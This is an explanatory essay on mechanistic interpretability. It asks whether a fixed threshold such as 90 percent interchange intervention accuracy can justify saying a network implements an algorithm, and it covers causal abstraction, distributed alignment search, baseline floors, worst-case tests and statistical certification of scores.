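# Can a threshold for saying that a network implements an algorithm be justified?

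## How interchange interventions test whether a network implements an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by describing the computation inside it. A network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and anyone who has its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can follow every step. But a person learns little from following a billion multiplications, so researchers look for a shorter description, an algorithm with a few steps and meaningful variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare this to cognitive science. Cognitive scientists can study a mind as biochemistry or as observable behaviour, but they may also learn something from the level in between, which David Marr called the algorithmic level.

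A plausible algorithm can still be wrong, and the interchange intervention is one of the main ways to check it against the network. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and sees whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Repeating this many times gives a percentage of correct predictions. Researchers need a threshold to turn that percentage into a yes or no answer about whether the network implements the algorithm, and 90 percent is a common choice. Whether this or any other threshold can be justified depends on what the test measures.

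### Why correct outputs and encoded variables are not enough

The Stanford AI Lab introduces interchange interventions with a network that receives three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. It asks the reader to assume that the network never makes a mistake. The network might add a and b first and then add c. It might instead add b and c first, add all three in one step, or have memorised a table of answers. Each of these procedures outputs 6 for the input (1, 2, 3), and they agree on every other input too, so more test data can't show which one the network uses.

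Whether a network adds or looks up answers in a table matters for predicting its behaviour on untried cases, because only a procedure that adds will keep working for unfamiliar numbers. The Stanford AI Lab also points to networks that answer every test question correctly but fail some interchange interventions. These networks use a good solution that differs from the one the researcher had in mind.

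To look inside a network, researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some quantity, such as a + b, from the network's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the state contains enough information to work out a + b, but the network may not have computed the sum. The state might hold only copies of a and b, which the probe then adds itself. Even if the state does hold the sum, later parts of the network may not use it. In the Stanford example, swaps could show that one of the three hidden states plays no causal role, which would be the case if changing it never changed the output. Probes are still useful for choosing places to test, but to find out whether the network uses what a probe finds, the researcher has to change the state and observe the effects on later parts of the network and the output.

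### Swapping one variable in a network that adds

The theory behind the test treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. The rules also settle what happens when somebody sets a variable by hand: the set value replaces the rule for that variable, and everything that depends on it follows as usual. For the network that adds, suppose the hypothesis is this algorithm:

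$$S = a + b, \qquad O = S + c$$

Here S is an intermediate variable and O is the output. On the input (1, 2, 3) the algorithm computes S = 3 and O = 6. If someone sets S to 9 directly, O becomes 9 + 3 = 12, while a and b stay at 1 and 2. The network is a causal model in the same sense. Its variables are the activations of its neurons (the numbers they hold while the network processes an input), and its rules come from the weights.

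To compare the two, a researcher has to specify an alignment, which states which part of the network corresponds to which variable of the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, defines an alignment as having two components. The first divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a remainder that corresponds to nothing. The second is a set of functions that translate the values of each group into values of the matching variable. Translating the inputs and outputs is easy, because people already know how they feed numbers to the network and read its answers. For an intermediate variable such as S, the translation starts as a stipulation: whatever state the group is in when the network processes (1, 2, 3) counts as "S = 3", because S is 3 when the algorithm runs on that input. The stipulation fails immediately if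 two inputs with different values of S put the group into the same state. Otherwise, the experiment has to test whether the group's state affects the rest of the network in the way that the corresponding value of S affects the rest of the algorithm.

Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, S is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source. Transplanting that value into the base run predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then does the same to the network: run it on (4, 5, 7), record the activations of the group aligned with S, run it on (1, 2, 3), overwrite the group with the recorded activations, and let the remaining layers finish. No ordinary input is involved in the result. The network ends up in a mixed condition, with a and b coming from one problem and c from another, and this is why the test can tell apart procedures that agree on every ordinary input:

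| What the swapped state carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| the finished total | 16 |
| nothing that later layers use | 6 |

The hypothesis predicts an output of 12, but that output is only one data point, and a network could produce it for some other reason.

The hypothesis holds exactly when no swap ever breaks it. Causal abstraction is the name for this relation: the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, under a given alignment, if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write this as

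$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network (the "low-level" model), $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm (the "high-level" one), $x$ an input, $I \leftarrow i$ the act of setting some of the network's variables $I$ to the values $i$, and $\tau$ the translation that the alignment supplies. The equation must hold for every input and every intervention that the translation covers. One failure is a counterexample. Interchange interventions check only part of this, since they insert only states that the network reaches on some real input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, a formal treatment from 2026, accordingly defines "interchange abstraction" as a separate and weaker relation.

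A complete check has to cover every possible swap, which is feasible only for small tasks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a toy task whose input is four shapes, each of three possible kinds. That makes 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 triples for swaps that take two variables from two different sources. They built a network by hand to implement the algorithm, and a computer can confirm that the two match in every case. If a, b and c are single digits, the adding network has 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, which is still feasible. Nobody can list every sentence a language model could take as input, so researchers test a sample, and even a perfect score on it doesn't show that exact abstraction holds.

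### The score and its symbols

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{IIA}(\mathcal{H}, \mathcal{L}, (\Pi, \pi)) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{Out}}(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{Out}}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big]\Big]$$

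The alignment $(\Pi, \pi)$ consists of $\Pi$, the division of the network into groups, and $\pi$, the set of translation functions. The letter $i$ now stands for one complete intervention, meaning a choice of base, source and variable, and the researcher draws interventions from the intervention distribution $P$. $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after the swap, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding swap, which $\omega$ specifies. $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{Out}}$ discards everything except the output. $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. If 930 of 1,000 drawn swaps match, the estimate of IIA is 0.93.

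Ordinary accuracy is a special case of this formula. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's. Near misses score zero under the formula, so if the algorithm predicts 12, an output of 13 scores the same as an output of 500.

Researchers differ on what counts as one success. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) counts a pair of inputs as a success only if the swap works for every variable in the algorithm, while many other reports score each variable separately. Suppose that an algorithm has two variables and the network scores 0.95 on each. The stricter score is also 0.95 if the failures occur on the same pairs, but 0.90 if they occur on entirely different pairs. If the threshold is a score above 0.9, the network passes only in the first case, even though each variable's separate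 score is 0.95 in both.

### Distributed alignment search

So far the alignment has matched S with a particular group of neurons. Networks are rarely so tidy. Suppose the adding network does its work in two neurons, whose activations are

$$h_1 = S + 2c, \qquad h_2 = 2S - c$$

and suppose the output layer computes $0.6h_1 + 0.2h_2$, which comes to S + c. The network adds correctly, and it passes on a + b as a single quantity. Yet neither neuron is S. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the activations are 9 and 3, and on the source input (4, 5, 7) they are 23 and 11. Swapping the first neuron alone gives an output of 14.4, and swapping the second alone gives 7.6. Since the algorithm predicts 12, a researcher who tried the neurons one at a time would conclude that the network does not implement it.

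The problem is the choice of axes. The combination $h_1 + 2h_2$ equals 5S, and $2h_1 - h_2$ equals 5c. Using these as the coordinates (divided by $\sqrt{5}$ to preserve lengths) puts S on one axis and c on the other. The researcher can then take the first coordinate from the source and keep the second from the base. Converting back gives activations of 15 and 15, and the output is 12. Geiger and colleagues make the same point with a small network that computes logical "and", whose hidden layer rotates its input by 20 degrees. Swaps in the neurons' coordinates fail until the researcher undoes the rotation.

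In a toy network one can find the right axes by inspection. For a layer with hundreds of neurons, Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search, usually shortened to DAS, which learns them. It replaces the plain swap with a swap in rotated coordinates:

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Proj}_{S}(R\,h_{\mathrm{source}}) + \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{rest}}(R\,h_{\mathrm{base}})\big)$$

Here $h_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $h_{\mathrm{source}}$ are the activations at the chosen layer on the base and source inputs. $R$ is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the axes without stretching them. $\mathrm{Proj}_{S}$ keeps the k coordinates reserved for S, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{rest}}$ keeps all the others. $R^{-1}$ converts the result back into ordinary activations $h^{*}$, and the network continues running from there. An algorithm with several intermediate variables gets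 several reserved blocks of coordinates, each of which can take its values from a different source input.

To find $R$, the researcher first picks a layer and a value of k, then prepares a large set of swaps and uses the algorithm to label each one with the output it predicts. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the label is 12. Starting from some initial $R$, the researcher performs the swaps and measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels using cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the labeled answer. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks, then adjusts $R$ to reduce the penalty. This changes only the alignment, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. Finally, the researcher computes IIA with the best $R$ found.

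An IIA from DAS measures how well the algorithm fits under the best rotation the search found. The search uses the algorithm's own predictions as its target, so it matters which swaps go into the final score. The scores in the 2023 paper are the best of three runs and come from the same swaps that trained the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports a score from intervention data that the search has not used. It also describes the alignment map more generally, as a learnable, invertible function, of which a rotation is the simplest kind.

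The first demonstration used a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair does. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair. Geiger and colleagues trained a small three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly, then looked for the two variables. In the first layer, which had 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 0.88 with one dimension for each variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. A search through groups of neurons in that layer reached at most 0.60. In the third layer, DAS reached only 0.50, no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers. The IIA for the same network and algorithm therefore ranged from 0.50 to 1.00, depending on which layer the researchers examined and how many dimensions they allowed for each variable.

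### From a percentage to a yes or no

The theory's only sharp threshold is 100 percent, the score required for exact abstraction. Geiger and colleagues do not expect networks trained on complex real tasks to reach it. They describe a score of α below 100 percent as approximate abstraction "on average" to degree α, which only restates the score, and they set no minimum for α. They come a little closer to setting one in *Causal Abstraction*, where the algorithm counts as an "η-approximate abstraction" of the network if the score is above a cutoff, η. But they leave the value of η to whoever applies the definition.

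*Mechanistic Validity*, an online guide to evaluating claims about the inner workings of networks, gives a threshold of 0.9. Its home page names no author or institution, and its taxonomy page gives a last-updated date of May 2026. On the page about interchange interventions, *A02 — Counterfactual DAS / Interchange Intervention Accuracy*, a table for interpreting results pairs "IIA > 0.9 across variable pairs" with the verdict "Circuit faithfully implements the causal variable". (A circuit is the part of a network that does a given job.) The page offers no argument for 0.9 over 0.8 or 0.99. It does warn that a good score does not show the alignment to be unique, and elsewhere the guide insists that no single high score validates a claim about a circuit. An anonymous guide carries little authority, but the table is a clear example of going from a percentage to a verdict.

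The result of applying such a rule depends on details that the rule leaves out. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports scores for an algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed to explain how GPT-2, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Some of the model's attention heads (components that move information between words) suppress the repeated name, and others, the name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. In the unmodified model, swaps succeed in 99.5 percent of cases at the name movers but in only 64.5 percent at the suppressing heads. The second figure rises to 93.0 percent in a version of the model given extra training to concentrate the behaviour in fewer components.

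Under a 0.9 threshold, the retrained model would count as implementing both steps, and the original GPT-2, which the algorithm was meant to explain, would count as implementing only one. That could be correct, or the algorithm could be right and the alignment slightly off, because these tests assigned each variable to a fixed set of heads and did not search for the best-fitting directions as DAS does. A score below the threshold doesn't show whether the algorithm or the alignment is wrong. *Circuit Condensation* uses the scores only to compare versions of the model under one fixed hypothesis, which doesn't require a threshold for "implements".

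Some papers also make unqualified claims without stating a threshold. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses IIA and DAS, among other tools. According to its subtitle, Llama, a family of language models from Meta, "uses Base-10 Addition" to reason about cyclic concepts. A title has no room for a percentage, but it is the part of a paper that other people repeat.

In the 2023 paper on DAS, Geiger and colleagues report an IIA of 1.00 on hierarchical equality, which is the only threshold the theory provides, and write that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". They also tested BERT, an older language model, on whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. They again found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00, for a variable recording whether one word entails the other (as "dog" entails "mammal"). But a second search showed that this variable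 split almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 and 0.98, into separate representations of the two words. They concluded that the model was storing the pair of words at that point and had not yet worked out the relation between them. The equality network's variables did not split under the same check. Since both alignments had a perfect score, it took the second search to show that the two networks should be described differently.

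Shared tests for these methods mostly describe implementation in terms of degree. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each matching swap as "a piece of evidence" for the hypothesis and IIA as the degree to which the algorithm faithfully abstracts the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition to locate variables inside language models, and scores entrants by the proportion of swaps that produce the expected change. These scores are enough to rank entrants, but someone who wants to rely on a network because it implements a certain algorithm needs more than a ranking.

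There is some evidence that researchers take the further step without explaining it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that they offered scores of this general kind as support for causal claims, but none had a section stating the assumptions under which the scores would support those claims. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, so the audit doesn't show how common this is, though a second audit of 30 papers with two human coders had similar results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists a related problem, "threshold arbitrariness", among the limitations of the evaluation framework it recommends. The accuracy that counts as success may have no theoretical basis and will need to be calibrated empirically.

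## What a 90 percent score means, and how precisely it can be known

A single threshold for every experiment doesn't make sense, because the same score is better evidence in some experiments than in others. This is mainly because the algorithm often predicts that a swap will change nothing. In the adding network, swapping S between two inputs with the same a + b should leave the output unchanged. With random digits, this is true of 6.7 percent of swaps. A researcher who aligned S with neurons that have no influence on the output would therefore still get an IIA of about 7 percent, because the network would keep giving its original, correct answer.

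Seven percent is too little to mislead anyone. But many of the tasks that researchers study have only two possible answers, and then the share can be much larger. Suppose that the algorithm's answer stays the same in 80 percent of the swaps, and that the network never makes a mistake on ordinary inputs. Swaps that have no effect on the network now score 80 percent. This is the floor, the score that arises when the swapped state does nothing. The ceiling is the best score one could expect if the hypothesis were true. A score is easier to compare with others after rescaling it to the distance between the two:

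$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

With a ceiling of 1, a raw score of 0.9 is rescaled to 0.8 if the floor is 0.5, and to 0.5 if the floor is 0.8. For the adding network it drops only slightly, to 0.89. A network needs a raw score of 0.98 to reach a rescaled score of 0.9 when the floor is 0.8.

A rescaled score still doesn't show which kind of swap failed. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 swaps should leave the answer alone, 200 should change it, and 900 match the algorithm's prediction. If all 100 failures are among the 200 swaps that should change the answer, the network followed the algorithm on only half of those swaps. If they are all among the other 800, the network made every change that the algorithm predicted, but 100 swaps also changed the answer when they shouldn't have, perhaps because the swapped state carries something besides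 the variable. The rescaled score is 0.5 in both cases, so it is better to report the two groups of swaps separately. RAVEL, a benchmark on facts about entities such as cities, does something similar. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes it, one RAVEL score measures whether a swap transfers a city's language, and another measures whether the city's other attributes, such as its continent, stay the same.

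Floors can differ even between hypotheses about the same network. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a small pricing task. The prompt gives a lower and an upper price and then an amount, and the model should say yes only if the amount lies between them. They tested four algorithms that all solve the task. To measure the floor, they replaced the rotation that their search had learned with a random one. (Some researchers also use random baselines to set the threshold itself, but here they only mark the bottom of the scale.) Alpaca gets 85 percent of the answers right, and the last column of this table uses that figure as the ceiling:

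| Algorithm | Floor | Best IIA | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the amount against the lower price, then the rest | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Check it against both prices separately | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Measure its distance from the midpoint | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Treat the price range as a single variable | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The raw scores of the second and fourth algorithms are only 14 points apart, but after rescaling, the second covers all of the available distance and the fourth covers about half. Wu and colleagues call the two algorithms that check the amount against the prices highly accurate hypotheses and the other two inaccurate.

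### When the network itself makes mistakes

Rescaled scores can exceed 1 because task accuracy is only a rough ceiling. A swap occasionally moves the model from a state that leads to a wrong answer into one that leads to the right answer. Usually, though, a network that often errs on ordinary inputs will also err after swaps. If the rule is "above 0.9", all four algorithms fail on Alpaca, including the one at exactly 0.90.

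Wu and colleagues also ran the search on prompts with one fixed price range, from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, where Alpaca answers about 94 percent correctly. The algorithm that checks the lower price then scored 0.94, and the alignment they had found scored 0.95 on a price range that the search hadn't used. This algorithm now passes under the same rule. The model hasn't changed, and the main difference seems to be easier prompts.

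Whether to correct for this depends on what the claim is supposed to cover. All four algorithms answer every question correctly and Alpaca doesn't, so none of them fully describes what Alpaca does. Its mistakes might come from an unrelated weakness, perhaps in the last step before it answers, and one could argue that such mistakes shouldn't count against a hypothesis about its intermediate variables. Wu and colleagues note that IIA could reach 100 percent for an error-prone network if the algorithm predicted the errors too, so the ceiling of 0.85 applies only to algorithms that never err. A researcher who divides by it is making the weaker claim that the network implements the algorithm insofar as it gets the task right.

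A more direct remedy is to discard the inputs that the network gets wrong, which is the first step of the method in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. Wu and colleagues tried this as a side experiment. For the algorithm that checks both prices, the best IIA rose only from 0.86 to 0.88. If only Alpaca's ordinary mistakes had been holding the score down, it should have risen to nearly 1. Rescaling 0.88 with the same floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 1 gives 0.76, compared with 1.03 when task accuracy is the ceiling. Both corrections are reasonable, but the algorithm passes a threshold of 0.9 only under the second.

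They also tested the algorithm on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca answers wrongly, and found an IIA of 0.71. Since accuracy on these inputs is zero, they suggest that the model uses the same mechanism there and narrowly misses the right answer. But the score should be compared with that of a swap that has no effect, which can be well above zero. If there are only two answers and the network gets every base input wrong, such a swap will match whenever the algorithm predicts a change, because the network's wrong answer is then the predicted one. It would therefore score about 0.5 if these inputs resemble the rest. A score of 0.71 is still higher, but it is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it would be if the baseline were zero.

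### Averages and worst cases

Two experiments with the same floor and ceiling can reach 0.9 in different ways. The failures might be scattered over all kinds of input, or confined to a tenth of the inputs, on which the algorithm fails completely. Someone who wants to predict the network's behaviour on a particular input needs to know which.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* has a small example whose failures can be explained. The researchers trained GPT-2 to report whether "(q and r) or t" is true, where q, r and t are conditions that each hold half of the time. They deliberately aligned the final answer with a state in a middle layer and got an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded, they found that the state mostly carried t. A state that carried only t would score 0.81, close to the measured score. If "q and r" is false in both the base and the source, the answer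 is t and every swap works. If "q and r" is true in one and false in the other, half of the swaps fail.

Every swap also works if "q and r" is true in both inputs, but then the answer is "true" whatever t is. Under the algorithm, no swap in this group changes the answer, so the floor is 1 and a perfect score is no evidence. The same caution applies to a RAVEL result in the same paper, where an alignment for a city's language scored only 14.3 percent overall on new data, but about 98 percent within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so we would expect a score of 98 percent even from a swap with no effect. The researchers conclude that the alignment doesn't capture language in general.

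Sorting the inputs was more informative in a task where the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then answers a question about one of them. The researchers hypothesized that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24 percent of input pairs supported this hypothesis when the researchers swapped in both directions, and those pairs were concentrated among questions about the first three statements and the last one. A classifier that used the model's internal features to pick suitable inputs from new prompts found a group with an IIA of 98 percent. The same hypothesis can therefore score far below or well above a 0.9 threshold, depending on which inputs the claim covers. Narrowing the inputs is legitimate as long as the researcher narrows the claim to match.

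Researchers can also search for the inputs on which an explanation does worst. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three circuits that other researchers had published, including the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences. They kept the circuit's activations from one input, replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from another input, and compared the result with the full model's output. They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

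For the "Mary and John" circuit, the average divergence over a million input pairs was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic gift, such as a kiss or a necklace. Parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in those contexts, although the data contained only eight different gifts. Divergence was lower for a circuit that completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. Its average was 2.09 and its worst was 5.31, and even in the ten worst cases its most likely answer matched the full model's. This test was harder than the original ones because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired inputs that differed in everything, while the earlier datasets restricted which inputs could be paired.

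For IIA, the worst single swap is not a useful score, because only exact abstraction would pass. High percentiles are more practical for graded measures like KL divergence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples give a 95 percent chance of a valid upper bound on the 99th percentile, the value that only one pair in a hundred exceeds. The bound comes from a slightly higher percentile of the sample, to leave a margin for error. For the 99.9th percentile at 99.9 percent confidence, they need 31,236 samples. Without further assumptions, no sample can bound the maximum.

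Since then some researchers have tried to prove worst-case bounds instead of sampling. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software that checks a property of a network over a whole continuous region of inputs. They first searched for circuits in small image classifiers by the usual method of testing sampled inputs. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of those circuits stayed within the permitted distance of the full network throughout a small neighbourhood of those inputs. When they ran the check at each step of the search, every circuit they found met this standard, as the method guarantees, and the circuits were only slightly larger. But this search took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with well under a second for the sampling search, and the software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

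*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a set of candidate algorithms. Its method repeatedly finds an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, runs it on the network and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It stops when no intervention up to a chosen size distinguishes the remaining candidates. If the true algorithm was in the original set, every remaining candidate agrees with the network on every intervention up to that size, which is a much stronger result than a high average score. In the paper's experiments with images of digits, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

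If the set of candidates did not include the true algorithm, the certificate can be worthless without any sign of it. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested networks that bypass an internal unit that all the candidates relied on. Twenty additional random interventions exposed only 69 percent of the void certificates that covered this unit. For most networks of interest, nobody has a set of candidates that is sure to include the true algorithm, so averages over sampled swaps remain the standard evidence.

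### Estimating the score from a sample

An average over sampled swaps is an estimate of the average over all swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) sets out how precise such estimates are. The quantity to estimate, θ, is an average like the one in the IIA formula, taken over a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a distribution of interventions $\mathcal{Q}$. The result of one trial, Y, can be any number from 0 to 1, so the method also covers graded scores. The researcher has to declare $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ because changing either changes θ, so an IIA of 0.9 applies only to a particular way of drawing inputs and swaps.

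If the researcher fixes the number of trials n in advance and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the sample average $\hat\theta$. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Solving for n gives the number of trials for a margin of ε:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05, and a margin of 2 points requires 3.69 / 0.0008, or about 4,600 trials. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many trials. The size of the network and the number of possible inputs don't appear in the formula, so 4,600 trials are enough even for a language model.

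The swaps do have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Pairing 100 inputs with each other in every possible way gives 10,000 swaps but still only 100 inputs, and a single unusual input affects 199 of the swaps. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made their million pairs from 1,000 inputs of each kind, so they counted them as only 1,000 samples when calculating their confidence.

Suppose that 930 of 1,000 independent swaps match. Hoeffding's interval runs from 0.887 to 0.973, so it doesn't establish that the true score is above 0.9. This interval is conservative because it allows for the largest possible spread in the results. When each result is either 0 or 1, as with IIA, researchers can use an exact binomial interval, which here runs from about 0.91 to 0.95 and excludes 0.9. Readers can't tell whether the network has passed if a report gives only "0.93".

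### Checking early and testing many candidates

Few researchers wait for a fixed number of trials before looking at the results. They may look after 100 swaps, again after 500, and stop once the score is clearly above the threshold. A 95 percent interval doesn't account for this. It has up to a 5 percent chance of missing the true score at each look, so repeated looks give a researcher several chances to stop on a score that is too high. With twenty separate samples, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 64 percent. With repeated looks at one growing sample, the chance still rises, but more slowly, because the looks share data.

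Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that has a 95 percent chance of containing the true score at every sample size at once. The simplest way to build one is to divide the permitted error among all the possible looks. The interval after n trials gets an error probability of

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

and these probabilities add up to δ over all n. Putting $\delta_n$ in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula gives the width. After 1,000 trials, the margin at 95 percent confidence is 9.5 points instead of 4.3, and a margin of 2 points takes about 31,000 trials instead of 4,600. In return, the researcher may look after every single trial and stop at any time.

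A second construction is usually much cheaper. Imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the true score is m, starting with one dollar. The gambler chooses each stake λ before seeing the result of the next trial, and after n trials has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

If the true score is m, this is a fair game, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 dollars or more. So if the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the researcher can reject m at 95 percent confidence. The interval contains every value of m that the researcher hasn't rejected. When nearly all swaps match, the results hardly vary, so bets against a value that is too low make money quickly and the interval shrinks fast. In Asiaee's experiments, this method needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials than the Hoeffding version.

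Researchers may also want to draw more swaps of the kind that have failed, to find out what goes wrong. A plain average over such a sample would underestimate the score. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the swaps, so that one drawn twice as often as it would be under $\mathcal{Q}$ counts half as much. Concentrating on likely failures didn't reduce the number of trials needed in these tests. To show that one poor network scored below 0.70, ordinary sampling took a median of 88 trials, while two targeted methods took 118 and 201. To show that a better network scored above 0.90, ordinary sampling took 1,217, while the targeted methods took 3,800 and 1,708. Each method was run only five times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

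A researcher who tries many alignments and reports the best will also tend to overstate its score. Suppose that 100 alignments all have a true score of 0.88, and the researcher tests each on its own 1,000 swaps. The best will typically score about 0.906, passing the threshold by luck alone. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, a margin of 2 points then takes about 10,400 trials per candidate instead of 4,600. Even 1,000 candidates would take only about 13,200 each, because the number of trials depends on δ only through a logarithm. The best scores for Alpaca were selected in this way, from seven layers and many positions in the prompt. The correction doesn't apply directly to DAS, which has no list of candidates to count, so its final rotation needs to be tested on fresh swaps.

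### Certified scores for MNIST and GPT-2

Asiaee tried these methods on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images, with over 98 percent accuracy. Each explanation was a simplified version of the network that kept between 64 and 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. In each trial, Asiaee sampled two images, swapped the values of a random selection of the retained units between them in both the original and the simplified network, and checked whether the two networks still predicted the same digit.

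The results depend heavily on how many units each trial swaps. When each retained unit had a 50 percent chance of being part of the swap, no simplified network came near 0.90, and the best scored 0.689. When the chance was 10 percent, several passed. The table shows four of them, with the number of trials that Asiaee needed to certify a score of at least 0.90 in the 10 percent condition:

| Simplified network | Score, half swapped | Score, a tenth swapped | Trials, betting | Trials, Hoeffding |
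|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least variable units removed, 256 left | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Units merged, 256 left | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Random units removed, 256 left | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |
| Units merged, 64 left | 0.462 | 0.929 | 1,813 | more than 10,000 |

The third row matters most for the question of thresholds. Asiaee removed half of the units at random, and the remaining network was still certified at 0.90. The score really is above 0.90 for swaps of this size, but it can't be evidence that these particular units perform the computation, because they were chosen at random. Part of the explanation is probably that even a poor simplification would score high, since swapping a tenth of 256 units changes only about 26 of the 512 in the layer, which will often leave the predicted digit unchanged. A threshold of 0.90 also doesn't distinguish good simplifications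 from perfect ones. An exact copy of the network took 64 trials to certify, the same as the network in the first row.

The score can also depend on how agreement is measured. With a tenth or a fifth of the units swapped, Asiaee found no detectable difference between counting matching digits and comparing the networks' full output probabilities. With half of them swapped, one simplified network scored 0.674 on matching digits and 0.578 on a measure based on KL divergence, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a similar dependence in comparisons between circuits of equal size found by the same method. Changing the type of intervention used in the evaluation changed how often the worse circuit got the better score.

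For GPT-2, Asiaee returned to the "Mary and John" sentences and replaced IIA with a different score, the share of the model's preference for the right name that comes back when one restores a circuit's activations in a run on a corrupted sentence. Circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads all scored between 0.959 and 0.972. The betting method certified the 13-head circuit at 0.90 after 102 trials and the 3-head circuit after 110, so this threshold doesn't distinguish between them either. Because these scores are averages over all sentences, they can also easily hide the failures on romantic gifts.

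Asiaee checked the intervals by running the MNIST test 500 times and counting how often they contained the true score. The main text reports that the betting method's intervals did so in 93 to 100 percent of runs. Appendix G shows that the 93 percent figure comes from 90 percent intervals; it would be too low for 95 percent intervals. In the hardest condition, Asiaee looked after every ten trials and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. There, the 95 percent intervals contained the true score in 96.6 percent of runs, and the 99 percent intervals in 99.2 percent. The Hoeffding intervals contained it every time because they are so wide. The guarantee therefore held in this check, which covered only one simplified network.

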